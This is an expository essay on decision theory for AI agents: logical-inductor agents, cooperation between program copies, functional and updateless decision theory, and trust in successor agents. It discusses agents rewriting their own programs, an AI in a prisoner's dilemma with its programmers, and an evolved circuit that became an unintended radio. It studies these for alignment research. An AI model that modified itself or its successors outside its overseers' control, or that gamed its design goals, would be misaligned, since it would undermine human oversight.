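Oesterheld and colleagues make testing part of what it means to be rational, without requiring random choices. In each round, their agent picks an action and estimates its reward, on a scale from 0 to 1. It also considers a list of hypotheses, each of which recommends an action and promises a reward. The agent has to meet two conditions:

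- In the long run, its estimates do not exceed its actual rewards on average.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must have tested it by following its recommendations, and the total shortfall of rewards below promises in those tests must grow without limit.

Suppose the two bills are worth 0.5 and 1, and consider the hypothesis "take the 10 and get 1". The agent gets 1 every time it tests this hypothesis, so the shortfall is always 0, and the agent can estimate its reward at less than 1 only finitely often. Since its estimates can't exceed its rewards in the long run, the proportion of rounds in which it takes the 10 must tend to 1.

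A program can meet both conditions by holding an auction in each round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the amount it can afford. The winner pays its bid, chooses the action and collects the reward. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance, so one that has lost all its money can bid again later. The pessimist's strategy fails because a hypothesis can influence the agent only by promising more than the others do, and the agent then finds out whether the promise was true.

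This agent can also handle a problem on which the standard theory contradicts itself. One option pays 0.5. The other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option, and 0 otherwise. If a logically omniscient agent knew it would choose the first option, it would see that the second was worth 1 and choose that instead, which would make the second worth 0. The agent of Oesterheld and colleagues gets 0 whenever it tries the second option, so it settles on the first, without ever needing to know what an option it didn't take would have paid.

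The guarantees apply only in the long run, over a sequence of decisions, and only to the reward in the current round. An agent that considers every hypothesis computable within a given time limit needs more time than that limit. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether such an agent could also have the coherence properties of a logical inductor.

### Two copies of one program

So far U has contained the agent only once. Soares and Fallenstein consider two identical deterministic agents that play a prisoner's dilemma once, without communicating. Each knows that the other is identical, and each cares only about its own payoff:

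| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 3 | 1 |

Causal decision theory, which counts only what an action causes, treats the other agent's choice as fixed. If the other agent cooperates with probability p, the agent expects a payoff of 2p from cooperating and 2p + 1 from defecting, so it defects whatever p is. Both agents reason this way, so each gets 1.

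Logical probabilities connect the two choices, although neither causes the other. The agent doesn't yet know what its program will do, but it can prove that both copies will do the same. It therefore gives probability 0 to the two cases in which their choices differ. It expects 2 given that it cooperates and 1 given that it defects, so it cooperates.

Cooperating can be the better choice even if the two programs are not identical. If the other agent makes the same choice with probability q, cooperating is worth 2q and defecting is worth q + 3(1 − q) = 3 − 2q, so cooperating is better if q is above 3/4. Soares and Fallenstein suggest that an AI system could face such a dilemma with its own programmers, who might predict its choice with 90 per cent accuracy. Cooperating would then be worth 1.8 and defecting 1.2. The right value of q may be hard to find, since the other program may be written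 in a different programming language or deliberately disguised. A reasoner that can't prove that two programs agree could still use similar cases to estimate how likely they are to agree.

Oesterheld and colleagues show that two of their agents can learn to cooperate in this game. But by the same theorem, the agents can instead settle arbitrarily close to any other mixture of outcomes that gives each an average of more than 1, the amount an agent can guarantee itself by defecting.

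Conditional probabilities can also link things that an agent should keep apart. In another example from Soares and Fallenstein, an investing program believes there is a 0.4 per cent chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who can predict the program perfectly finds out whether there is a scandal. He sends a message demanding $100 million if there is no scandal and the program will pay, or if there is a scandal and the program will refuse. Suppose the message arrives. Given that the program pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million. Given that it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. So an agent that compares these expected values pays. But a program that pays gets the message whenever there is no scandal, so it loses an average of

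0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150 = $100.2 million,

while one that refuses loses an average of only $0.6 million. Refusing does not cause scandals.

*Functional Decision Theory* (2017), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, proposes that when an agent imagines acting differently, it should change everything that depends on the output of its decision procedure, and nothing else. In the two examples, the other copy's choice and the researcher's prediction depend on that output, but the scandal does not. The agent therefore cooperates with its copy and refuses to pay the researcher. To apply this rule, the agent has to know which things depend on its output and which are merely correlated with it, and assigning a probability to every sentence does not provide that information.

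### What would be true if a theorem were false?

If the agent's program cooperates, "the program defects" contradicts a theorem of PA. To work out what would happen if it defected, the agent has to suppose something provably false. Philosophers call such a supposition a counterpossible, and Demski and Garrabrant call it a "counterlogical".

Cole's factors show why this is difficult. Before 1903, a mathematician could reasonably ask what would follow if 2^67 − 1 were prime. One consequence would be that Lucas had made a mistake. Someone who has checked Cole's multiplication can still suppose that the number is prime, but then some line of the multiplication must be wrong, and nothing in arithmetic determines which one. In ordinary logic, every sentence follows from a contradiction. Soares and Fallenstein ask which laws of logic should fail in such a case and how their failure should affect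 other sentences. They are not certain that the question has a meaningful answer.

*Functional Decision Theory* calls the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical". Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is likely a contradiction. So people can reason well about a supposition that may be impossible, as long as they don't know whether it is. The example doesn't cover an agent that has already worked out its own choice. Keeping the agent ignorant until it acts would avoid the 0/0, but its conditional values may still be wrong, as the table for the two bills shows.

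Some philosophers have objected to the proposal. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, a referee who reviewed a paper on the proposal for a philosophy journal reports that the editors rejected it because serious problems remained after a round of revisions. The referee also thinks the theory is wrong. Demski and Garrabrant consider whether there may be no correct way to imagine a different choice, with each agent inventing its own. They reply that something would still need explaining, because people have no trouble taking the $10.

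### Choosing before finding out

Wei Dai's updateless decision theory asks what the agent would have wanted to commit itself to before it learned its situation. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, illustrate it with a problem called counterfactual mugging. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it gives the agent $100 if the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that sees heads and considers only what it can still gain keeps its $10. Before the toss, however, a policy of paying is worth

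0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = $45,

so an updateless agent pays.

The predictor could use the parity of a distant digit of π instead of a coin, with odd in place of heads. An updateless agent would then have to judge the policy by the probabilities it had before computing the digit. The second of Garrabrant's two obstacles is that logical inductors do not support this kind of reasoning about computations. Their early prices can be almost anything. If an early price gives "the digit is odd" a probability of 0.99, the policy of paying seems to be worth 0.01 × 100 − 0.99 × 10 = −$8.90, and the agent refuses. It also refuses if it waits until it has computed the digit and found it to be odd. It would need to use its beliefs from after it has learned that about half of such digits are odd but before it has learned this one.

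Demski and colleagues use the example of a coin of unknown bias. The agent sees some practice tosses before the one that counts. If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after these particular tosses, the agent should use them to estimate the chance of heads, and pay if that chance is below 10/11. If the predictor averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore them and pay. Demski and colleagues would like an agent to treat the results of its own computations like the practice tosses, learning from them unless it has a reason not to. They do not yet know how to do this, partly because it is unclear what counts as an observation when an agent only thinks.

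### Trusting a successor

An agent that can rewrite its program or build another agent must decide how much to leave to its successor. Demski and Garrabrant compare this with driving to an unfamiliar city, where the driver plans a route but not every movement, and trusts her later self with the details. A logically omniscient agent has no use for such trust, because if it knows its later self will choose well, it already knows what that choice will be. Löb's theorem is an obstacle for agents that need a proof that their later reasoning is sound. A logical inductor trusts its later prices, but trust in later beliefs is not enough to establish trust in later actions.

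Demski and colleagues define trust in terms of actions. An agent trusts a later agent if it would not prefer to modify that agent when given the chance. Suppose an agent will later choose between two plans, which it now values at 6 and 8. Because it isn't sure its decision rule will pick the better plan, it might expect a value of only 7 from whichever plan the rule picks. It would then gain 1 in expectation by rewriting itself now so that it must choose the second plan. If it expects at least 8, it has no reason to interfere.

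Their main theorem generalizes this for a version of updateless decision theory that chooses one action at a time. A self-modification that forces a later action is worth as much as outwardly acting the same way now and then taking that action later, so it can't be worth more than the best pair of actions. If the agent expects its own decision rule to do at least as well as the best pair, no self-modification is worth more than leaving its program alone. The agent needs to know which rule it will follow later, but not which action it will take.

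The theorem rests on strong assumptions. A modification may change only one later choice, and the agent must be rewarded for what it does, not for how it thinks. The agent must also have no trouble coordinating with itself. Suppose it chooses between a red and a green button twice, with its memory erased in between, and gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks the other choice is red with a probability above 2/3, it presses red, and it would do better to rewrite itself. The assumption that it expects at least 8 from its own rule is also demanding. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and they think the theory still lacks a realistic account of limited reasoning. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a manuscript on a personal website, claims that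 the agent may underestimate its later choices as long as the error tends to 0 on average as it learns.

In 2026 Demski began working on trust between reasoners. MATS's *Abram Demski*, a profile for applicants to a research mentoring programme, describes a model with two logical inductors. One represents human scientific and philosophical progress, the other represents progress in AI, and the question is when one should trust the other.

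### Does this matter for AI systems?

Soares and Fallenstein argue that testing alone cannot show that a very capable system will decide well in situations its designers never imagined. They cite an experiment by Bird and Layzell, who used an evolutionary algorithm to design a circuit that produces an oscillating signal. The algorithm instead turned tracks on the circuit board into a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. Designers need to understand why a system's way of making decisions works to be confident in it outside its tests.

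A system will not reliably repair its own decision procedure. A causal decision theory agent that is about to be copied would rewrite itself to cooperate with the copy, because this raises its payoff from 1 to 2. If it can rewrite itself only after the copying, it considers the copy's choice independent of its own and leaves its program unchanged. Demski and Garrabrant add that a theory can be useful even if nobody runs the agents it describes, just as computer scientists learn from abstract models far too slow to use.

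A trained neural network, however, doesn't search for proofs about its source code or run a market in sentences. Even some researchers who work on the theory of agents doubt that logical uncertainty is what makes such networks hard to trust. Engineers can run a network on any particular input and see what it does. They don't know which inputs it will receive or what it has learned in training, but they can investigate both with ordinary experiments. An AI system that builds a successor would probably also train a new network instead of proving theorems about a rewritten program. It would then need to understand what training produces, as human engineers do now.

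The theory also makes few predictions that an engineer could use. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that logical induction puts no upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can do and gives no useful estimate of how much computation it needs. Demski and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems "have a long way to go" before they offer much practical advice. According to MATS, Demski hopes the research will eventually produce such advice for work on language models, and meanwhile tries to guess what that advice will be.

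The objections apply more strongly to some of these problems than to others. The spurious proof depends on a design that nobody uses for practical systems. The prisoner's dilemma between copies requires only that people can copy a program or predict what it will do, which is as true of a trained network as of an agent that reasons in PA. The results on trust fall in between. Any system that can build a more capable successor must decide whether to rely on it, but the theorem of Demski and colleagues assumes that the agent knows its successor's decision rule, and nobody can yet write down the rule that a large trained network follows.
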